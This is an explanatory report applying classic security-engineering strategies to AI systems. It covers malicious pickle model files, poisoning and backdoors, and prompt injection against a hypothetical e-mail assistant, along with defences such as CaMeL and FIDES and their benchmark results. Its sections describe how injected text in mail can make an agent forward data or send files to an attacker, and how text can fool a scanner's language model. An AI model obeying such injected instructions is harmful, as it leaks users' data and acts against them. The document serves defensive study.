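# Security assurance strategies for AI systems: avoiding vulnerabilities, detecting attacks and limiting exposure

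## The three security strategies and what changes when a component is learned

Security engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with building and maintaining systems that resist deliberate attack. *Software Engineering, 10th Edition* (Sommerville, 2015) treats security, along with availability and quick recovery, as necessary for trusting a system. Its chapter on security sorts protective measures into three strategies. Developers can design a system so that it has no weakness to attack, detect attacks and stop them before they do harm, or limit and repair the harm from attacks that succeed. The chapter's examples come from clinics and share trading, and involve software whose rules were written by programmers. An AI system has at least one component that learns its behaviour from data, and some of the usual ways of carrying out the strategies are unavailable for that component.

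### Assets, vulnerabilities, attacks, exposure and controls

*Security Engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Sommerville (2006), explains the vocabulary with a clinic that keeps its patient records on a computer. The records are the asset, something of value that needs protection. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit to cause loss or harm, in this case a password system that lets staff choose guessable passwords. An attack is the exploitation of a vulnerability, usually deliberate and from outside, as when somebody guesses a password and poses as an authorised user.

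Exposure is the loss or harm that a successful attack causes or could cause. Sommerville lists the consequences of the break-in at the clinic: patients stay away because they no longer trust the clinic with their data, a sports star takes legal action, and the clinic's reputation suffers. A control is a measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful, such as a password checker that rejects proper names and dictionary words.

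How much protection an asset deserves depends on the exposure. The same slides rate a single patient's record as normally low in value, though possibly high if the patient is prominent. They rate the whole database as high in value because every consultation needs it. An attack can break an asset's confidentiality (outsiders read the records), its integrity (someone alters them) or its availability (doctors cannot open them during a consultation).

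### Avoidance, detection, limitation

*Security Engineering*, Central Connecticut State University's course notes on Sommerville's chapter, reproduces a classic example of each strategy. *Vulnerability avoidance* means designing the system so that vulnerabilities do not occur. For example, an external network attack is impossible on a computer with no external network connection. The textbook itself, previewed in O'Reilly's *13.1 Security and dependability*, is a little more careful, noting that devices such as USB drives and authorised users who abuse their access remain problems even then.

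Few organisations can disconnect their systems, so avoidance usually means removing one class of weakness. *Software Security Assurance Process* (Sommerville, 2014) gives the example of array bounds. A program that writes past the end of the memory set aside for a list can let an attacker take control. Java checks the bounds automatically, so attackers cannot exploit this weakness in Java programs. Millions of programs are written in C and C++, which have no such automatic check but allow more efficient software.

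*Attack detection and elimination* is meant to catch attacks on existing vulnerabilities before they cause any loss. For example, a virus checker finds and removes viruses before they infect a system. *Exposure limitation and recovery* is meant to limit the damage from attacks that succeed. A backup policy, for example, lets an organisation restore damaged information.

Sommerville compares the three strategies with fault avoidance, fault detection and tolerance, and fault recovery in reliability engineering. The comparison is useful, but its limits matter a good deal for AI. Faults are accidental, whereas an attacker can probe the defences over time and hide the cause of a failure, and may even want the shutdown that a safety engineer would treat as the safe response. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often a system will fail under attack.

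The three strategies work together on a single threat. In Sommerville's share-trading example, an unauthorised person places malicious orders. To avoid this, the firm can require a separate password for dealing. To detect it, the firm can e-mail a copy of each order to the account's owner and watch for unusual trading patterns. To limit the damage, it can provide a way to undo trades, refund customers and insure against the resulting losses. Each control costs money and makes the system less convenient to use, so organisations weigh expected losses against the cost of preventing them and accept the losses that remain.

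The strategy a control belongs to depends on which harm is being considered. Sommerville classifies the e-mailed copy of the order as recognition, but the order may have gone through by the time the owner reads it. The e-mail is then too late to prevent a false trade on the market and can only start the repair, though it may well arrive in time to prevent a permanent loss of money from the customer's account.

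The security of AI systems has the same ambiguity. Suppose a filter checks a model's output and withholds a harmful answer. Someone who studies models would call this damage limitation because the attack on the model has already succeeded, while the company that runs the service would call it detection because no harm has occurred yet. Both descriptions are valid, so a claim that a product "stops" some share of attacks means little unless its maker specifies the harm. For a deployed system, the natural choice is loss to an asset, such as a leaked file or a false payment, and by that definition the filter is a form of detection.

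### What written code offers and a learned component lacks

Sommerville names four ways for developers to build confidence in the security of conventional software: reviewing the system against known types of attack, hiring a team to try to break in, running analysis tools such as password checkers, and formally verifying the system against a security specification. One item on his checklist for reviewers is whether the program always checks its inputs against an input specification, since badly formed inputs are a common source of vulnerabilities.

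These strategies are imperfect even for conventional software. Security requirements mostly state what shall *not* happen, and Sommerville notes that developers usually cannot turn such statements into simple constraints for the system to check. He also acknowledges, in *13.5 Security testing and assurance* (O'Reilly), that organisations often deploy systems with security loopholes. Developers have fewer tools for securing learned components.

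A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a paper on the safety standard for software in cars, contrasts it with a "programmed component", which somebody implemented in a programming language. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because some older parts of computers, such as caches and processors' branch predictors, also adapt to their inputs, as *Learned-Database Systems Security* (2022) observes. Still, the difference is large for a neural network with very many trained parameters, and it shows in four places.

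*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains why learned components are hard to verify under ISO 26262, which requires engineers to specify a component's safety requirements completely and then verify each refinement of the design against its specification. A specification covers a whole set of possible inputs, perhaps an infinite one, while a training set only lists examples. Training can't replace verification, because it makes the component "correct by construction" only with respect to those examples. Developers can't easily write the missing specification either, since they turned to machine learning for tasks like perception because nobody could write down what the program should do.

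This obstacle applies more to the model than to the system around it. Nobody can define exactly which messages are manipulative, but ordinary code can check the rule "no file from the payroll folder goes to an outside address", whatever the model produces.

In place of conformity to a specification, learning theory offers a guarantee about averages. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, spell it out. Let *D* be the unknown probability distribution from which inputs *x* and correct answers *y* come. A model *h* has a loss *l*(*h*(*x*), *y*), which measures how wrong its answer is, and a risk *r*(*h*), the expected loss over *D*. Write ĥ for the model that training finds and h₀ for the best model of its kind. With enough training examples, and a training procedure that finds a good fit to them, the guarantee reads

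P( |r(h₀) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

This guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the trained model's average loss is within ε of the best achievable. It holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution *D* as the training data, and an attacker changes the input distribution by choosing what to send. It also covers only the average loss, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly wrong on rare inputs. Suppose a mail classifier errs on one ordinary message in a thousand. If an attacker finds one such message and sends only that, the classifier is wrong on everything the attacker sends, while its measured accuracy on ordinary mail remains 99.9 percent.

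*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes, from a safety engineering perspective, that probabilistic guarantees tied to the training data do not ensure the acceptable failure rate that critical software needs in all circumstances. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts machine learning with cryptography, where researchers can often prove an algorithm secure under stated conditions. No comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and researchers have begun to publish impossibility results for some common defences. Developers therefore tend to adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may later defeat it.

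A reviewer can read a program and follow what it will do with a given input. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* points out that learned models vary in how easily people can interpret them. The nodes of a Bayesian network for weather prediction stand for concepts that people defined, such as temperature, whereas a neural network encodes its knowledge in a form that is much harder to interpret. An assessor then has less to go on in judging whether the neural network works as intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that software security "relies on understanding how a component or system works", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*.

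Conventional vulnerabilities generally start as programming mistakes, which programmers can often fix with a small, local change once they are found. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) argues that such a fix is rarely possible in machine learning, because data shaped the behaviour and no single line of code is at fault. The nearest equivalent may be to correct the training data and retrain the model. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3, it decided the bug was not critical enough to justify retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million.

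Patching a learned component can reduce its accuracy and move the weakness elsewhere. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to protect image classifiers against small malicious changes to their inputs. The winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, yet the same kind of change still worked more than half of the time. A defence against images altered to hide a tank may also make it easier to produce images in which a tank seems to appear.

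These figures come from one competition among image classifiers some years ago and should not be taken as current estimates of a defence's drawbacks. Conventional flaws can also be hard to fix. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, hardware flaws whose fixes came slowly and made computers run slower. But their broader point, that clean local patches are normal for written code and unusual for trained models, still seems to hold. An earlier paper on industry practice, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), describes further difficulties. Microsoft could suspend its chatbot Tay after users corrupted it with their inputs, but a firm may be unable to suspend models already running on customers' devices. If it ships a repaired model, it is unclear how it would show that the new model performs as well as the old one and no longer has the same weakness.

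Designers conventionally keep users' data in separate compartments, so that each person sees only what they need. *Learned-Database Systems Security* points out that a learned component breaks this separation when it learns from several users' data and then serves all of them, because one user's records can influence what another user sees.

### Attacks along the life of a model

Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, find vulnerabilities at every stage of development, including some in the algorithms that nobody can yet fully remove. It is convenient to group the main attacks by stage, because each stage gives outsiders a different point of access.

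Building a model begins with collecting data. *Poisoning* is tampering with the training data to make the trained model misbehave. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can reach even the Internet data that developers use for large-scale training.

During training, an attacker may plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a small square of white pixels could make an image classifier return the label the attacker wants. The attacker can do this by poisoning the training data or by controlling the training code. Control over the code is a particular concern for organisations that outsource training.

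The finished model is then distributed as a file, often through public collections. Attackers can exploit this step with *malicious files*. NCSC guidance warns that Pickle, a common storage format, lets a file run arbitrary code when someone loads it. The attack targets the ordinary software that opens the file, so it can work even if the model inside behaves normally.

Once a model is deployed, attackers can query it, and queries alone are enough for two attacks. *Model extraction* copies a model's abilities or parameters by querying it many times. *Membership inference* works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. A record's presence there can itself be secret, for example if the data came from the patients of one hospital.

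Other attacks work through the inputs a model receives in use. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output, such as a stop sign altered so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign. *Prompt injection* is text in material a language model processes that makes the model act for an attacker instead of its user. It is possible because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text joined together. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly.) A *jailbreak* is a prompt a user writes to get a model to produce output its developer meant it to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different defences, even when their wording looks alike, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection.

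Opinions on how much these attacks matter outside the laboratory have shifted. In 2022 Lohn and Hoffman judged published attacks on machine learning to be brittle and more a warning than a threat. By 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that researchers and attackers had demonstrated such attacks under real-world conditions, and that the attacks were steadily growing in sophistication and impact.

### An e-mail assistant as a running example

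A hypothetical company gives its staff an e-mail assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches the company's files and can send messages. Its design follows a pattern that Vassilev and colleagues describe, in which organisations connect language models to internal databases and documents and let them take actions through software tools.

In a typical request, an employee asks what a supplier wrote about a delivery date and whether that date fits the contract. Ordinary code fetches the relevant messages and files and combines them with the employee's question and the developer's standing instructions. The model receives all of this as one text and returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs another search or sends a reply. If the model requests a tool, ordinary code runs it. Suppose also that the company obtained the model from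 an outside vendor and trained it further on its own past correspondence so that replies match the house style.

The most obvious assets are the contents of the mailboxes and files. The authority to send mail in an employee's name is also an asset, and losing it is probably more dangerous, because colleagues and customers act on such messages and may transfer money in response. The further-trained model is also valuable, and it may contain traces of the correspondence it was trained on. The service becomes an asset too once staff depend on it.

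Quite different people can reach these assets, and by different paths:

| Who | What they can touch | Attacks open to them |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who knows an employee's address | The text and attachments of incoming mail | Prompt injection; adversarial examples in attached images; poisoning, if the company later trains on this mail |
| Outside partners with access to shared folders | Files that the search may return | Prompt injection |
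| Employees | Requests to the assistant and its answers | Jailbreaks, model extraction, membership inference |
| The model's supplier, and whoever hosts its files | The model before it arrives | Backdoors, malicious files |
| Staff or contractors who run the further training | Training data, training code, the finished model | Poisoning, backdoors |

As the first row shows, the company cannot use the textbook's simplest protection, cutting the assistant off from outsiders, because the assistant has to read their mail. The company also cannot rely on the model to detect when something has gone wrong. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* tells designers to plan for a sudden rise in a model's error rate and to find a way of detecting it that doesn't depend on the model.

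The harm a successful attack could do depends mainly on the tools the model can use. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to treat a language model as "inherently confusable" and to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the e-mail assistant, the worst case is that a stranger could search the company's files and write to its customers from an employee's address.

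## Malicious model files: the three strategies applied to ordinary code

Before the e-mail assistant can answer, a program on the company's servers has to load the vendor's model from a file. If the file is malicious, its commands run with the loading program's permissions. The weakness is in code that programmers wrote, so all three of Sommerville's strategies apply to it unchanged.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

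A trained model in memory is a collection of Python objects, mostly large arrays of numbers. To share it, a developer has to convert the objects into bytes, and the recipient has to convert the bytes back. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file is a small program, and a simple interpreter inside Python runs its instructions one by one to rebuild the objects (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PickleBall*).

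Most of these instructions build plain values such as numbers and lists. A few make the interpreter import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file. Pickle includes these few because complicated objects often need their own functions to rebuild them. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs system commands. The call happens during loading, before anyone runs the model.

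Security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011. Pickle spread anyway because it was convenient. Python is the main language for machine learning, pickle can save almost any Python object, and popular libraries such as PyTorch adopted it. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the risk as acceptable when the field was young, but not once people routinely shared models. Hugging Face runs the largest public collection of models. According to Kellas and colleagues, researchers have found pickle files there that stole credentials, collected details of the victim's system or gave an outsider remote control of the machine.

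### A format with nothing to execute

Hugging Face released an alternative format, safetensors, in September 2022. Under Hugging Face's specification, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header, followed by the header itself, which is structured text describing each array, and then the raw numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader doesn't need to check whether a call is harmful. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the header's 100-megabyte limit stops a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

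Even when a file format contains no code, the program that reads it can have flaws. The AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI therefore commissioned an outside audit of safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution, but did find some imprecision in the specification. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists among its findings vague rules that could lead two programs to read the same header differently.

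The same list includes an arbitrary code execution vulnerability in the tool for converting old PyTorch files to safetensors. A converter has to read the old file first, and if it uses ordinary pickle loading to do so, it runs the same risk that safetensors removes.

Safetensors is now the default format for new files on Hugging Face's hub, but older pickle files remain. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 percent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. Repositories with only pickle files received more than 400 million downloads a month. Many publishers who had converted their models also kept the pickle version for older software.

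*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 (9.3 percent). This suggests that most new projects manage without pickle, but the figure can't be compared with the earlier one to show a change over time, because the sample excludes older repositories. Large organisations such as NVIDIA and IBM still use pickle, and the most popular of the files had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

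### Restricted loading and its flaws

PyTorch offers a restricted loading mode for files still in the old format. The interpreter still runs the file's instructions but blocks any function not on a short list of approved ones. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* calls ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe" and announces that the restricted mode will become the default from version 2.6.

The restricted mode rejects some harmless models because they need functions that aren't on its list. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4 percent) contained at least one model that the mode would reject. Some libraries switch the mode off so that their users' models keep working. Users of flair, a text-analysis library that does this, depend on scanners and their own judgement instead.

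PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, tries to block fewer harmless models by writing a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It reads the library's source code, works out which functions a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks the others. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall and PyTorch's mode both blocked all the malicious ones, but PickleBall loaded 79.8 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 62.3 percent for PyTorch's mode. An attacker might still combine permitted functions into something harmful, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

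The more serious problem was a flaw in the restricted mode itself. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run commands on the victim's machine even with the restriction on. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an 18 April 2025 entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, points out in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had described this mode as safe. People who had followed the official advice were exposed until they updated to version 2.6.0.

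A second flaw followed in January 2026. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), a malicious file loaded in restricted mode could corrupt memory and potentially run code in any PyTorch version before 2.10.0. The record's assessment of 30 January lists no known exploitation. But fixes can be slow to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists two releases of the Debian operating system whose PyTorch packages are still vulnerable, and one of those packages is version 2.6.0, which fixed the first flaw.

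Restricted loading still uses a powerful interpreter but limits what it can do, so its safety depends on those restrictions having no mistakes. Safetensors doesn't need such restrictions, and although its reader can also have bugs, the reader's task is much simpler.

### Scanning files for dangerous calls

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions the file would import against a list. ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions, while Fickling uses a list of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on files in its hub, uses both.

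Lists of forbidden functions have an obvious weakness. Python libraries contain a great many functions, new releases add more, and an attacker needs only one that the list's maintainers overlooked. A list of permitted functions fails in the other direction, because it flags every harmless model that uses something unfamiliar. Qin and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, along with their own scanner, DITTO:

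| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The two error rates cover only the files each scanner could read, which makes PickleScan's zero look better than it is. The malicious set includes seven files designed to get past scanners, and none of the three older tools could scan them. A company that treats "scan failed" as "nothing found" would let all seven through.

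These miss rates are probably too low for another reason. Most of the malicious examples come from the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled, and earlier scanners had already caught 82 of the 84 malicious files in it on Hugging Face. Malicious files that no scanner has noticed can't be in the sample.

False alarms are a problem on the hub as well. Hugging Face's scan gave a result for 8,859 files in the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious function for an ordinary purpose. When a third of files carry a "caution" label, users have little reason to take it seriously. The study left out repositories with few downloads, so it doesn't show that malicious files are rare on the hub.

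DITTO gets its better figures by looking at how a file uses a function. It simulates the loading process without making any risky calls, extracts the steps that matter for security, and asks a language model whether they look like the normal rebuilding of a model. The results depend heavily on the language model used. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. Although the scanner checks for a conventional weakness, its language model is a learned component with weaknesses of its own. For example, an attacker could put text in the file to persuade the model that the file is safe. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but its developers acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed.

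Scanners can have ordinary bugs too. On 2 December 2025 the security company JFrog published *PyTorch Users at Risk*, which disclosed three flaws in PickleScan that let malicious files pass. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PickleScan Vulnerabilities Expose AI Model Supply Chains* gives each a severity of 9.3. The Hacker News (2025) reports that JFrog notified the developers on 29 June and that a corrected version came out on 9 September, about ten weeks later. It also mentions another flaw, found by other researchers, that could let a file leak sensitive information when loaded.

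More gaps in the list of forbidden functions have since emerged, showing how such a list tends to improve one omission at a time. *CVE-2025-71353* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a dangerous function that PickleScan failed to flag before version 0.0.28. INCIBE published at least three more such records on the same day, 4 July 2026, each for a different function. PickleScan had closed all four gaps by its September 2025 release, so they affect only users who haven't updated.

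### Loading in isolation

If a malicious file gets past the scanner, the damage depends on what the loading program can reach. NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommends designing the wider system to limit the impact of a compromised machine-learning component. The company can load a model file in a separate process or container that has no network connection and holds no passwords or access keys. Code that runs there can't steal credentials or contact its author. Qin and colleagues similarly used an isolated container when they had to load doubtful PyTorch files.

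The company behind the e-mail assistant could combine this with conversion. It would open the vendor's pickle file in a temporary container, save the numbers as safetensors, copy only the new file to the server that handles mail, and delete the container. This also deals with the risk that Trail of Bits found in the conversion tool.

Isolation has limits. A flaw in the container software might let the code escape, and malicious code inside the container could alter the model's numbers before the conversion finishes. The new file would then be safe to load but might not contain the model the vendor trained. Isolating the loading step also doesn't restrict what the model does later, when the assistant is running and needs access to mail and files.

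### What a signature proves

Cryptographic signing can show who made a file and whether somebody changed it on the way, which none of these controls does. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models, which often consist of many files. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It then signs a list of the hashes with a private key that only the publisher should have. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The check fails if any file differs.

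A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files. A hub that stores the model, or an intruder who breaks into the hub, can't alter the files without the recipient noticing. The recipient still has to decide whose signatures to trust, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, advises signing as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication.

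CoSAI acknowledges that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. A publisher can attach a signed statement that the model achieved some test score, but the signature proves only who made the statement, not that it is true. Signing also doesn't make the file format safe, because a publisher can sign a malicious pickle file as easily as a harmless one. CoSAI gives the example of an organisation that checks signatures and also bans pickle files.

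### Why avoidance works for files

Safetensors succeeds because model files don't need pickle's dangerous feature, the ability to call any function. They only have to carry numbers and enough description to put them in the right places. The ability was a convenience for programmers, and giving it up took a moderate amount of work, mainly converting old files and rewriting libraries that store more complicated objects. The e-mail assistant, by contrast, can't give up reading strangers' mail, because its job requires it.

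The protection also covers only the loading step. An attacker who plants a backdoor during training stores it in the model's weights, which safetensors preserves exactly.

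## Avoiding vulnerabilities by separating instructions from data

The e-mail assistant has to read strangers' mail, but its designers can try to ensure that nothing in that mail acts as an instruction. Database programmers faced a similar problem and found a clean solution.

### How databases keep input from becoming a command

Many websites use a language called SQL to look up information in a database. Suppose a supplier portal asks visitors for a company name and shows that company's orders. A carelessly written program pastes the visitor's text into an SQL command and sends the result to the database. A visitor who types the punctuation that ends a name can then add SQL of their own. The database runs it because nothing in the command shows where the programmer's text stops and the visitor's begins. This attack is called *SQL injection*, and it can expose or alter an entire database.

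A *parameterised query* sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The program first sends the database a command with a blank where the company name belongs, and the database determines which operations to perform. The program then sends the visitor's text, which the database only compares with the names it has stored. If the text looks like a command, the database still treats it as a company name and finds no match. This protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

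The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because both attacks exploit programs that join trusted and untrusted text, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025), David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them separate. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can mark outside text as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but these measures add a distinction that next-token prediction lacks. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that nothing will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries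 mitigate SQL injection.

This argument, based on how current models work, explains why a low failure rate gives weaker protection than a parameterised query, though it doesn't prove that nobody could build a model with a firm boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works, so Willison considers a detector that catches 99 percent of injections a failure by the standards of application security.

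### Leaving the model confusable

If the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, designers can try to make its mistakes harmless. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for agents, which are programs that let a language model choose and use tools. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they look for useful agents with a narrower range of tasks.

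Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern* in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answers under labels such as "summary 1", so the privileged model can instruct the code to show summary 1 to the user without receiving its contents.

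The pattern stops an incoming message from adding an action, but not from corrupting the data that a legitimate action uses. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a document to the address in some meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant will send the document to the wrong person. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it.

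### CaMeL on the e-mail assistant

Suppose an employee tells the assistant, "Send our delivery schedule to the contact named in the supplier's last e-mail." In CaMeL, the planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

```
message  = last_email(sender="supplier")
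address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact's address",
                                 message, type=EmailAddress)
schedule = find_file("delivery schedule")
send_email(to=address, attachment=schedule)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the supplier's message and attaches tags to it. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it.
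2. It gives the message to the quarantined model, which returns something in the form of an e-mail address. The interpreter stores the answer as `address` without showing it to the planning model.
3. It tags `address` as untrusted too, because the value was derived from an untrusted message.
4. It fetches the schedule and tags it with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before sending anything, it checks a policy, a rule written in ordinary code. The policy might allow the e-mail only if the recipient's address is trusted or already on an approved list. Otherwise the interpreter refuses or asks the employee to confirm.

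An instruction in the supplier's message to forward the whole mailbox has no effect, because no line of the program forwards a mailbox. If the message causes the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, the program still reaches its last line, but the policy check stops it there.

The program corresponds to the SQL command, and the mail supplies only values. The main difference is that a value can do harm here, since an address determines who receives the file. CaMeL therefore needs policies in addition to separating instructions from data.

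### What AgentDojo shows about protection and cost

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack (workplace chat) environments. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). Each test hides an attacker's instruction in the data for a user task, then checks whether the agent completes the task and whether it achieves the attacker's goal.

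According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's original evaluation showed much better security than earlier defences, with a comparatively small drop in completed tasks. Reruns by other teams also found strong security, but the drop was often larger. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark, while *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) ran it three times on each banking task. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on all 97 tasks without any attacks.

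| Rerun | Policies | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all environments | On | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all environments | On | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |

All three teams were presenting their own systems, used different models and may not have set CaMeL up as well as its developers would. The setup has to give the planning model a description of each tool's output format, because the model writes code to handle the output before seeing any. AgentDojo doesn't supply these descriptions by default.

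In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, 22 tasks failed under both CaMeL and their own extension of it because the planning model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a program that didn't do what the user wanted. Another 17 failed because both systems blocked the program for breaking a security rule. A more capable planner should reduce the first kind of failure, but it probably can't do much about the second if the task itself requires moving data in a way the rules forbid.

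CaMeL still stopped nearly every attack in the banking test with its policies turned off. Garby and colleagues explain that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack need an action that a program for the user's task would never contain. For example, a program that summarises recent transactions does not need to make a payment. The fixed program alone therefore stops about two thirds of the attacks, and the policies matter for the rest.

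The clearest comparison between CaMeL and an undefended system uses AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents solve together. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL, with its policies off, lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

CaMeL also needs more computation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. The increase is much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 35 times as many output tokens on 17 such tasks, largely because the planner has to write long programs that anticipate everything the screen might show.

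### What the other designs give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. Each limits the agent in a different way:

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that requires reading the results |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before reading outside text | Changing the plan later; protection for the contents of an action |
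| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split into separate documents and narrow answers |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads outside text, and the planner handles its answers unseen | Plans that depend on the text; protection for the contents of an action |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The planner writes a program before any outside text arrives | Steps the program didn't anticipate |
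| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording after turning it into a query | Details of the request that the query leaves out |

The last pattern mainly defends against malicious users, such as a customer trying to talk a sales chatbot into a discount, so it does little for the e-mail assistant. For e-mail assistants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute and the dual-model pattern. They expect neither to make the assistant much less useful, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what a message says. But a malicious message could still influence the text of a reply. For example, it might get the assistant to hide confidential information in invisible characters, which an employee checking the draft could easily miss.

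Microsoft's system FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planner work one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Every piece of data carries a label with two parts: whether it is trusted, and the set *R* of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

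R = R₁ ∩ R₂

that is, only the people allowed to read both. If the purchasing and legal departments may read a contract, and purchasing and the supplier may read an e-mail, then only purchasing may read a summary of the two.

FIDES enforces two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it, and it may send information only to people in *R*. Developers can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the recipient field.

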